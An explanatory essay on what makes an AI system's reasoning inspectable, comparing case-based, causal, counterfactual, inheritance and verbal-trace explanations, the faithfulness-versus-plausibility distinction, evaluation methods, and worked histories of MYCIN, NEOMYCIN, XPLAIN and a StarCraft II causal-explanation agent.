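# Which properties make an AI's reasoning inspectable by people: past cases, causal chains, sensitivity analysis, concept inheritance and verbal reasoning traces

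## What it means for people to be able to inspect an AI's reasoning

Explainable artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to explain to people how a computer system reached an answer, or why they should accept it. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, traces the work to the 1970s, when the builders of expert systems (programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists) let users call up the rules behind a conclusion. Interest revived with deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of numerical weights. Unlike rules, these weights would mean little to almost anyone who read them.

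Researchers have called systems explainable for different reasons. Some systems cite a past case. Others lay out a chain of causes, state what would have changed the answer, or derive the answer through general concepts, and language models write out their reasoning in words. Reasoning is inspectable when a person can use what the system shows to tell correctly what the system relied on, predict its answers and notice its errors. Some definitions in the field are weaker. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. A system could meet that definition with a clear account that left its reader unable to predict anything. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) comes closer by defining interpretability as the degree to which an observer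 can understand the cause of a decision, because an account that gives a false cause would not meet that definition.

### One verdict, five explanations

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Imagine a program that judges whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. It takes five inputs: the drinker's sex, frame size, how much they drank, what they ate beforehand, and how long they spent drinking. (Real studies have used blood-alcohol prediction too, but the program, the drinkers and the numbers here are made up.) A woman of slight frame has had five single measures of gin in two hours, after a light snack. The program's verdict is that she is over the limit, and it could print any of these explanations:

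- A past case: another slight woman had five measures in two hours after a sandwich, and she was over the limit.
- A causal chain: the snack did little to slow the alcohol on its way into the blood, a slight body holds less water to dilute it, and in two hours the liver cleared only part of it, so the concentration rose above the limit.
- A change that would flip the verdict: with four measures instead of five, she would have been under the limit.
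- Inheritance, the rule by which a concept takes over the properties of the more general concepts above it: a slight woman is a kind of drinker with little body water, and any such drinker is over the limit after more than four measures in two hours, so this woman is too.
- A written trace, which the program produces before its verdict: she is slight and has hardly eaten, five measures is a lot for someone her size, two hours is too short to work it off, so she must be over.

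A reader can use each of these differently. With the past case, the reader can compare the two cases but has to guess which similarities matter. The flip shows one point on the boundary between the two verdicts but not what role the meal played. The inheritance version includes a general rule that the reader could apply to another slight woman. The causal chain and the written trace cover the most and are probably the most satisfying to read, but nobody could tell from the wording alone whether the program had used any of it.

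### How the answer arose, and why it is a good one

Suppose the program stores a few hundred past drinkers, finds the one most like the new drinker and copies that person's result. That past case is then the reason for the program's answer, and deleting it might change the answer. An account of how the system reached its answer is a process explanation. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses this kind of classifier as its example of a model whose procedure is itself clear.

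Now suppose that the program is a neural network, and that a separate routine looks up a similar drinker after the network has decided. The text on the screen is the same, and the case still gives the reader some reason to think the verdict is right, but the network didn't use the case to reach it. The case is now a supporting explanation, which is an account of why an answer is good, whether or not the system used those reasons. The same doubt applies to the causal chain, which could be the output of a model that calculated absorption and clearance, or a textbook paragraph that the designers attached to every positive verdict.

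Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008), in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*, call the two aims transparency and justification. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) names Swartout's 1983 program XPLAIN as one of the first systems to make this distinction. The same review warns that a justification can persuade people without teaching them anything about the system. Its example is an argument from authority, a notice that the best physicians in the country supplied the input. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that might justify stopping for a pedestrian as safe and lawful, which is true but doesn't show how the system got from the camera image to braking.

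Kofod-Petersen and colleagues consider a supporting explanation, or justification, often preferable to a bare display of the reasoning steps, which may not be enough for a user and can even be counterproductive. Lawyers have made a similar point about credit scoring. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that even if technical methods uncover a system's inner workings, a human operator still has to present the results in a form the affected person can act on. The European guidance it cites recommends both kinds of explanation: which data went into a profile and how the profile was built, and why those data are pertinent and the profile is relevant to the decision.

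The kind of explanation a person needs depends on what they want to know. The woman who had five gins wants to know whether to leave the car, and good supporting reasons will help her decide. Someone deciding whether to install the program in every bar in the country needs a process explanation, because only that can show how the program will treat the next thousand drinkers.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

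A process explanation can be wrong about the process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's answer, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Much of the earlier literature had conflated the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is incorrect or the explanation is unfaithful.

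An explanation can be faithful but unreadable. Suppose the drinker program consists of six thousand rules, each for some narrow combination of frame, meal and minutes, and explains its answer by printing every rule it tried, in order. Each line of the printout is true, but it runs to forty pages and no driver could use it. Lipton (2016) addressed this sort of problem in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* when he denied that rule-based systems, decision trees or linear models are interpretable by nature. He argued that a long enough rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. His strictest test, simulatability, is whether a person could take the inputs and step through every calculation to the answer in a reasonable time.

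In the opposite failure, the program ignores everything except the number of measures and returns "over" at five or more. The written trace still lists her frame, her snack and the two hours, because it was composed by a second component trained on explanations written by people. Jacovi and Goldberg describe such an arrangement, which favors plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A reader who believed this readable but false trace would expect the program to pass a heavily built man who had five measures over six hours with a large dinner. The program would fail him, and the second component would presumably generate plausible reasons for that too.

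Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case because it has legal consequences.

An investigator could expose the false trace by replacing the snack with a three-course meal, making the drinker's frame heavy, and checking whether the verdict changes. Researchers call a version of this erasure. They delete the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and expect the answer to change, or delete the unimportant parts and expect it to stay the same. One unchanged verdict proves little, since a drinker far above the limit stays above it after any meal. The investigator would need to test many drinkers, with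 plenty near the limit. A deeper problem is that erasure assumes, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. A meal may affect a fast drinker more than a slow one, and a test that removes one input at a time could miss that.

Fidelity is another common measure. When an explanation is itself a small model, such as a short decision tree, its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the system it explains. Fidelity is easy to compute, but it rests on the assumption that two models that always agree also reason alike. A program that copies the answer from the nearest past drinker and a program that applies a formula could agree on every drinker in a test for different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg present these assumptions as the field's working definitions and leave open whether they are valid.

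They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input. The flip at four measures might be right for slight women and wrong for heavy men, but it would still be useful to a slight woman who knew that. There is no settled way to measure degrees of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, the tests they use instead make different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

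### Explanations inside the decision and explanations added later

A post-hoc explanation is made after the decision, by a different method from the one that made the decision. One example is the neural network with its separate look-up routine, a pairing that *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) calls a twin system. The program that copies the nearest past drinker needs no twin because it shows the same case it used to decide. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still starts from this distinction between post-hoc and built-in explanations. It then sorts the built-in kind by Lipton's tests, including whether a person can inspect the whole model at once and work out its output.

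Jacovi and Goldberg advise against trusting an explanation just because it is built into a model, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, the part of a language-processing network that weights some words of the input above others. Researchers had taken those weights for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Simple models can also mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information about old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, a reader who sees only the two drinkers side by side cannot tell whether the nearest-case program's similarity measure counts frame size ten times as heavily as the meal.

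Some researchers defend post-hoc explanations. Lipton allows that a diagnostic model could usefully point a doctor to similar patients without revealing anything about how the model works. Preece observes that people also explain their classifications after the fact, so demanding full transparency from a deep network holds it to a higher standard than humans can meet. That seems fair, but it shows only that post-hoc explanations are familiar, not that they are accurate.

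Written reasoning traces are hard to assess because they come before the verdict and so look like part of the decision. But that order doesn't show whether the verdict depends on them.

### How researchers test whether people can use an explanation

Tests with people take two broad forms. In self-report measures, participants rate how clear, convincing or trustworthy an explanation is. Behavioural measures test what participants can do with it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys 100 articles on user studies and describes both, with questionnaires and rating scales as self-report measures and accuracy, completion time and task performance as behavioural ones. Not every behavioural measure shows whether people can inspect the reasoning, since a participant who finishes quickly may have understood the explanation or skipped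 it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three experiments for cases where there is no specific task, and all three fit the drinker program. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one, so this is a more structured form of self-report. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and a new drinker and predict the program's verdict. In counterfactual simulation, they see a drinker, an explanation and the verdict, and say what change would produce the other verdict.

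Doshi-Velez and Kim add that participants in forward simulation should match the model's output regardless of the true answer. This matters because most adults have some idea of who is drunk, so if the program is usually right, they will predict its output fairly well without reading any explanation. Researchers can tell whether participants understand the program, rather than just the effects of alcohol, only from the drinkers whom the program gets wrong.

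The same paper sorts evaluations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Who takes part | What it could look like for the drinker program |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Count the rules, or the words in each explanation, and treat fewer as better |
| Human-grounded | Lay people on a simplified task | Ask volunteers to predict the program's verdict on new drinkers |
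| Application-grounded | Real users on the real task | Let bar staff use the program during a shift and count the wrong verdicts they catch |

The evaluations further down the table are more expensive but more relevant. Counting rules is cheap and needs no ethical review, but the count is a proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that class of model. Volunteers are easier to recruit than specialists, and an experimenter can control how hard the task is, though a simplified task may leave out whatever makes the real one difficult. For trials with real users, Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations that people write for others doing the same job. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, regard studies with human subjects as the gold standard, though a rare one.

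### Why a high rating cannot show understanding

Suppose one group of participants reads the false trace about frame, food and time for the program that only counts measures. Another group reads the true account, that the program returns "over" at five measures or more and ignores everything else. The false trace would very likely get better ratings, because it agrees with what people already believe about alcohol and the true account sounds crude. Readers ought to find out that the program is in fact crude.

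Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user's knowledge and preferences. If people favour models that match their expectations, past a certain point human evaluation will reward similarity to the user's mistaken picture. This bias can also build up over time, because methods that score well get published and later researchers copy them. The mere presence of an explanation may also affect ratings, regardless of its content. Microsoft's *Guideline 11* for designers warns that it can raise trust and lead to over-reliance.

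Participants can judge whether an explanation is clear to them, but not whether it is faithful. To judge faithfulness, they would already have to know how the model works, and then, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, they would not need the explanation.

Behavioural measures avoid most of these problems, but they can favour explanations that have no connection with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. A drinker program that printed fluent paragraphs for its correct verdicts and garbled ones for its mistakes would have the same effect. Bar staff would catch its errors without knowing what it relied on. Someone would have to test the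 program itself by varying its inputs, as well as running any tests on the people who read its explanations, to find that out.

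## MYCIN: an expert system that showed its rules but not its causes

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose drugs to treat it. The program stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. It recorded the rules it applied and printed them on request, so people could see which rules led to an answer without having to vary the inputs.

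MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history from inside the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule MYCIN was currently trying. The group realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

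### From a goal back to a question

A MYCIN rule has conditions, a conclusion and a certainty factor. The certainty factor is a number that measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold, and a value of 1 means certainty. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation about an unidentified organism in a blood culture. MYCIN worked backwards from what it had to find out:

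1. The goal was to identify the organism. Rule 003 could do this with a certainty factor of .9, but it needed to know which family the organism belonged to.
2. The family became the new goal. Rule 037 could conclude, at .8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The organism had to be gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient must not have caught the infection in hospital.
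3. MYCIN already had the first three facts. It had no rule for the fourth, so it asked the doctor whether the infection was hospital-acquired.

Suppose the doctor answers no, and the stain and shape are certain, but an earlier rule concluded with a certainty of only .8 that the organism was facultative. MYCIN gave a group of conditions the certainty of the least certain one and multiplied that by the rule's own certainty factor, so the certainty of the family is .8 × .8 = .64. Several rules often supported the same conclusion. If two gave it certainties of x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so the second rule closed a fraction y of the gap between x and full certainty.

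### WHY went up the chain and HOW went down

Instead of answering the question about the hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then printed its current goal (finding the organism's family), the three conditions it had already established, the one it had not, and the conclusion that would follow, with its certainty factor of .8 and the rule's number. A second WHY moved up a level, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. Typing HOW showed where a fact had come from. When the doctor asked how MYCIN knew that the organism was facultative, it printed Rule 027, which had given certainty factors of .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). When the doctor asked about the stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

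Two design choices made this possible. MYCIN stored each consultation as a tree of goals and recorded under each goal which rules it had tried, whether each one succeeded and, if not, why it failed. The programmers had also built every rule from a stock of about 60 basic functions and written an English template for each function. A routine could therefore translate any rule into English, including one a specialist had just added, without anyone writing a separate explanation.

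The text on the screen was a translation of the code that MYCIN had run, so it was almost guaranteed to show accurately which rules led to the answer. A badly worded template could have misled the doctor, but no separate component was composing reasons. We cannot assume nearly as close a link between a language model's reasoning text and its answer.

Doctors could also ask about conclusions that MYCIN had not reached. When one user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN replied that only Rule 033 could have led to that conclusion, and that the rule required a round organism but this organism was a rod. Another user asked how MYCIN had used the organism's response to oxygen. The answer listed three rules that had used the fact, five that had failed because of it, and nine more that would have used it but had not succeeded. A doctor who suspected that the laboratory result was wrong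 would have known from this list which conclusions to doubt.

The trace could expose a bad inference as well as a bad fact. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY three times and learns what MYCIN will do if the answer is no. It will conclude, with complete certainty at each step, that the patient's immune system is not suppressed and therefore that the patient has not received corticosteroids. A rule that links steroids to certain bacteria will then fail. A doctor who had seen steroids on the patient's chart could have spotted the faulty inference before answering.

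Predicting MYCIN's next answer was harder. WHY showed one branch of the reasoning, but to predict the effect of changing a fact, a doctor would also have needed every other rule that bore on the same conclusion. The printed numbers gave limited help because they were running totals. For one organism, MYCIN listed three rules in favour of *E. coli* with the figures .47, .55 and .74. By the formula above, the second rule was worth about .15 and the third about .42, but the doctor would have had to calculate this.

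### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that within a few months he had written an essay on why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule tells MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. (Some accounts, including his own later one, put the age at seven.)

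He ran into this problem in practice when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanation facility and was surprised by how little it could do for a student. WHY and HOW could show which goal the tetracycline rule served and where the patient's age had come from, but not why age should matter. Age matters because tetracycline binds to minerals in growing bones, this permanently blackens the child's teeth, and people regard that as a harm worth avoiding. MYCIN contained none of the steps in this causal chain.

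A doctor who knows the causal chain behind a rule can tell when to break it. Clancey points out that discoloured teeth won't kill a child but the infection might, so a doctor with no better drug may have to prescribe tetracycline anyway. Someone who has only the rule can't tell whether it is meant to prevent stained teeth or sudden death. His other example is an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, among people who had not visited the valley where the organism lives. Unusual winds had carried it to them. A doctor who understood how people caught the disease could make sense of this, but MYCIN's rules could not have led to the diagnosis.

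MYCIN did not reason about teeth, so a faithful trace of its reasoning had to leave them out. Clancey found that the doctors often couldn't explain why their rules were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. He thinks they had stopped needing the intermediate steps, which hardly change from one patient to the next. The students lacked a supporting explanation of the rule, which no amount of detail about MYCIN's own process would have provided.

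Supporting explanations can be false, and they have no natural stopping point. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord points to bacterial meningitis. Research has since discredited that mechanism, though Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid. A student could therefore pass every test of the rule while believing something false about the disease. Each step in the tetracycline chain also has a more detailed one beneath it, down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches a concept they already know, so the right depth depends on the reader.

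The trace also left out some of MYCIN's own process. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic, and pointed to pneumococcus with a certainty factor of .3 and *E. coli* with .2. The age condition was there to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks, but the trace printed both conditions in the same form because the rule language had no way to mark the difference. A reader would naturally take both as medical evidence.

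The order of the questions was just as opaque, because WHY did not show users which orderings had a purpose. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule had a lower number, and the rules were numbered in the order people had typed them in. But the order of conditions within a rule was often deliberate. The meningitis rules checked that the patient had meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial, which amounted to a plan for narrowing down the diagnosis.

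Even the certainty factors were less clear than they looked, because in rules with a causal basis they generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how much it would matter to miss it when choosing treatment. A doctor who saw .2 beside a bacterium might have read it as a small probability, when the specialist had chosen that number partly because the bacterium was dangerous.

### Stating the strategy and keeping the justification

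Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, sorts expert systems' explanations into three kinds. His example is a car-diagnosis program that has traced a dead engine to a clogged fuel filter.

| Kind | What the program could print | What it needs beyond its diagnostic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The engine spluttered, and a spluttering engine may mean a faulty filter | A record of the rules it used |
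| Strategic | Of three engine systems, the fuel system came first because the symptoms pointed to it | An explicit plan for ordering the work |
| Deep | A clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails | A causal model of the car |

MYCIN offered only the first kind. Two later projects tried to add the others, and both had to change the program itself as well as the text it printed.

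To fix this, Clancey reworked MYCIN into NEOMYCIN, which kept its medical rules separate from its strategy. The strategy consisted of meta-rules (rules about how to use other rules) that mentioned no particular disease. One meta-rule dealt with common causes of the current hypothesis, and a later one directed the program to pursue unusual causes. A separate classification of diseases recorded which causes were unusual. If the hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program would find gram-negative rods among the unusual causes and add them to the list to investigate.

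Because the plan was written down, the program could print it. In Southwick's example, a user asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently, and NEOMYCIN replies that it is completing the diagnostic picture by looking into her medical history. This is still a process explanation, because the meta-rules did control the order of the questions. Clancey reports that making such explanations possible took the team many hours with the people who wrote the rules, working out what each condition was for. Printing the plan still didn't explain the tetracycline rule, because explaining that rule requires a cause rather than a plan.

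Clancey tried adding causes. He wrote a program that restated each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as a step in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and produces symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. Most rules supplied evidence for only one step of the story, and the reader had to fill in the rest.

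Clancey objected to making MYCIN reason through the causal story because a doctor usually can't observe its steps. People tend to start from the diagnosis and infer how the organism got in, so a program that tried to establish the route first would often get stuck. He thought doctors used causal knowledge mainly to make sense of a surprising symptom or to check a finished diagnosis. MYCIN's causal explanations therefore remained outside its reasoning. Looking back in his 1993 notes, he called such justifications post-hoc design rationales. They help people later interpret why somebody wrote a rule, and improve it, but they don't prove that the rule is correct.

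William Swartout's program XPLAIN tied the justification to the code more closely by writing the advice program itself, instead of relying on a person to write and annotate it. Swartout gave XPLAIN a model of the medical facts and causes, along with general principles of treatment. As XPLAIN wrote the code, it recorded which fact and which principle had led to each piece. His test case was digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the model, high blood calcium and digitalis both make the heart more excitable, and too much excitability can cause a fatal rhythm. One of the principles was to lower the dose when a patient's condition adds to a dangerous effect of the drug. From these, XPLAIN produced code that checked the patient's calcium and reduced the dose if the calcium was high. When a user asked why the program needed the calcium level, it could print the causal chain.

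For each patient, the advice program compared a number with a threshold, much as MYCIN compared an age with eight, without going through that chain. XPLAIN's deep explanation accurately described how the code was produced, which a run-time trace alone would have left out. This tied the explanation to the program more closely than Clancey's restated rules did, because an author who changed the causal model and reran XPLAIN would change both the advice and the explanation. A mistake in the model would also have affected both, so the explanation would have supported the wrong dose.

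### What doctors and auditors preferred

The usual evidence that doctors wanted explanations is Teach and Shortliffe's 1981 survey of 146 physicians, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and local doctors, out of 149 who were mailed the questionnaire. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions scored highest, with a mean of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored second lowest, at −0.45.

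These ratings don't show that doctors valued explanation over accuracy, because respondents never had to choose between a program that was right more often and one that explained itself better. The low-scoring statement was that a program should *never* be wrong, which few doctors would ask of a colleague. Teach and Shortliffe nonetheless concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The ratings are also self-reports of what doctors thought they would want, and 46% of the sample had no experience with computers. They show demand for explanations, but not which kind would help or whether doctors would understand a trace.

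Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared three types of explanation: traces, accounts of strategy, and justifications (roughly Southwick's deep explanations). In a laboratory, twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing that offered all three. The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

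That result fits Clancey's experience with the tetracycline rule. Professionals who already know the field may learn little from being told which rule a program applied, and more from being told why the rule holds. But Ye and Johnson studied only twenty people, and they measured whether those people came to accept the system's conclusions. A good justification for a wrong conclusion could presumably raise acceptance too. Ye and Johnson expect their result to carry over to other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. People in those fields would also have the most trouble noticing that a justification had misled them.

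A dissertation on the same question, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, gives more reason for caution about ratings. Whether a system provided justifications affected most of what its users reported, including how easy they found it to use, even though the justifications did not change how it was used. The participants seem to have rated everything according to how much they liked the system overall. The dissertation also found that having to press even a single key to see an explanation might affect whether people looked at it, and doctors using MYCIN had to type WHY.

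Southwick proposed judging explanations by whether people could act on a conclusion or reject it, which is a harder test than whether they accept it. He warned that some explanations leave users satisfied with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. To apply his test to the auditors, an experimenter would have to deliberately include some wrong conclusions, explain each one with a trace, a strategy or a justification, and count how many the auditors rejected.

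## A StarCraft II agent that explains its actions by causal chains

MYCIN could print its rules but not the causes behind them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to explain the actions of an agent by their causes, although the agent has no rules to print. The agent plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train soldiers and try to destroy the opponent. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions, received rewards for destroying enemy units and buildings, and came to favour the actions that led to more reward. The result is a policy, a function that takes the state of the game and returns the next action.

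The agent was also "model-free", meaning it never learned an explicit model of how the game works. Madumal and colleagues therefore built a separate causal model of the game to produce explanations. When someone asks why the agent built a supply depot, the explanation program follows the consequences of that action through the causal model until it reaches a reward.

### A causal graph with actions on its arrows

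A structural causal model describes part of the world with variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Every endogenous variable has one equation, which computes its value from the variables that directly cause it. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

The equations are causal because people can use them to work out the effects of interventions. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2026) defines an intervention as giving a variable a value while breaking its dependence on its own causes. Suppose players with more workers tend to build more supply depots, which they need to support a larger army. Someone who sees three depots can infer that there are probably plenty of workers. If a programmer adds two depots to the map, the number of workers stays the same, and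 only the things that depend on depots can change.

Madumal and colleagues extended this into what they call an action influence model, in which every arrow carries the name of an action. They cut the game down to four actions and nine variables. Part of the graph looks like this:

- Build supply depot: workers (W) → supply depots (S)
- Train marine: supply depots (S) and barracks (B) → allied units (A)
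- Attack: allied units (A) → enemy units destroyed (D₁) and enemy buildings destroyed (D₂)

A variable now has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The number of allied units (A) depends on the numbers of depots (S) and barracks (B) only when the agent trains a marine, so the equation F(A, train marine) takes S and B as inputs. D₁ and D₂, the variables with no outgoing arrows, are the rewards.

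The program learned the equations after people had drawn the arrows. As the agent trained, the program stored the state, action, reward and next state at each step. It then fitted each equation to the steps in which the agent had taken the relevant action. For StarCraft II, simple linear regression worked as well as more complicated methods.

### Answering "why" and "why not"

In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 allied units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and a user asks why. The program produces its answer in three steps:

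1. It finds the arrow named "build supply depot" and takes the variable at its head, S = 1, as the immediate reason for the action.
2. It follows the arrows onward until it reaches the rewards. This gives the chain S → A → D₁ and D₂.
3. It shortens the chain to the first variable, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves.

The third step removes nothing here because the chain is short. In a longer chain, such as P → Q → R → T → reward, the program would drop Q and R. Madumal and colleagues kept the end of the chain because psychologists had found that people explain actions mainly by their goals. They kept the beginning because a distant goal alone doesn't explain why the agent acted now.

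Answering "Why not build barracks?" takes more work because the program needs the chain for the rejected action, B → A → D₁ and D₂, and a hypothetical state in which barracks would have been the better choice. In the paper's example, that state differs from the real one only in that S is 3 instead of 1. The program keeps only what differs between the two states, so it contrasts one depot with three. A text template turns this into a sentence that leaves out both numbers: it was more desirable to build a supply depot, in order to have more depots, because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

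Madumal and colleagues call the 3 the optimal number of depots for that moment. It presumably comes from the depot equation. If that equation were S = W/4 (an invented coefficient), 12 workers would give three depots. The program fitted the equation to the agent's own games, so it predicts something closer to the number of depots the agent usually has after building one with 12 workers. Calling that number optimal assumes that the agent plays well.

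The same kind of gap can be used to predict the agent's next action. The program compares the current value of each variable with the value from its equation, finds the largest gap, and predicts the action attached to that equation. With linear equations, its predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method could not handle accurately.

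### What 120 people could predict, and what they reported

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. One group only watched the clips. The others could also ask why the agent had taken an action, or why it had not taken another, and they got an answer in words and a diagram. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0.

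| What participants saw | Mean prediction score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations from a more detailed graph | 10.20 |
| A statement that the action was likely to increase some relevant variable | 8.97 |
| The clips alone | 8.53 |

The causal explanations did significantly better than the clips alone (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable statements (p = 0.034). When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed, at about five and a half correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and a little over four with the clips alone. The more detailed graph did not significantly beat either baseline. Participants who asked more questions did not make better predictions.

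On five-point scales, participants rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable statements for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. They did not rate their own understanding significantly higher, although they predicted better. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

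The prediction scores are the stronger evidence, but as with the drinkers, people may be able to predict a competent system just by knowing the subject. Participants rated their experience of the game at only 2.02 out of 5 on average, but they learned from the causal explanations that depots and barracks allow a larger army and that a larger army destroys more. Testing them on clips of the agent playing oddly would have shown whether they had learned about this agent or just about StarCraft II. The experimenters also didn't ask anyone to identify a bad move, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations help people notice errors.

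### Causes in the game and causes in the agent

If a different agent built a supply depot every ninety seconds, whatever else was happening, the explanation program would still give the chain from depots to allied units to destroyed buildings as the reason. Every causal link in that chain would be true, but the agent's decision would not have depended on any of them.

Causes in the game have to be tested separately from causes in the agent. To check whether depots limit the size of an army, an experimenter can remove a depot and see how many marines the player can still train. To check whether the number of depots influenced the agent's choice, the experimenter should change only the agent's input, so that its network receives the number 3 instead of 1. If the agent then picks barracks, the number of depots mattered to the choice. The clockwork agent would still build a depot. The action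 influence model doesn't require this second test. Its equations reflect some of the agent's habits because the program fitted them to the agent's play, but many different policies can produce the same habits.

In the original paper, Madumal and colleagues said they wanted to explain behaviour using knowledge of how actions influence the environment, and that approximate equations would be good enough. They also argued that people can easily specify the direction of the causal arrows by hand and check it against data. In a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the group conceded that these are supporting explanations, which show why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it, because the equations model the environment and not the policy.

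The follow-up's remedy was a surrogate, a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent using records of what the agent had done in each state. To explain an action, the program lists the variables that the tree checked on the way to that action and keeps only those that also appear in the action's causal chain. In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot when it has four allied units and one barracks. The tree checked both numbers, but barracks are not on the causal chain that starts from supply depots, so the program cites only the allied units.

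The filter can remove a real reason along with the clutter. A causal chain runs forward from an action to its consequences, while a policy can base its choice on anything in the current state. If the number of barracks did influence the agent's decision to build a depot, the shortened explanation leaves that out. The tree is also only an imitation of the agent, and it matched the agent's next action 97.4% of the time in StarCraft II but only 72.8% in a simulated moon landing.

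### Actions that enable other actions

In the follow-up, the group also changed what the explanations contained, after collecting 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour from 30 people. Apart from the agent's actions and features of the game, people most often mentioned timing, especially what the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers.

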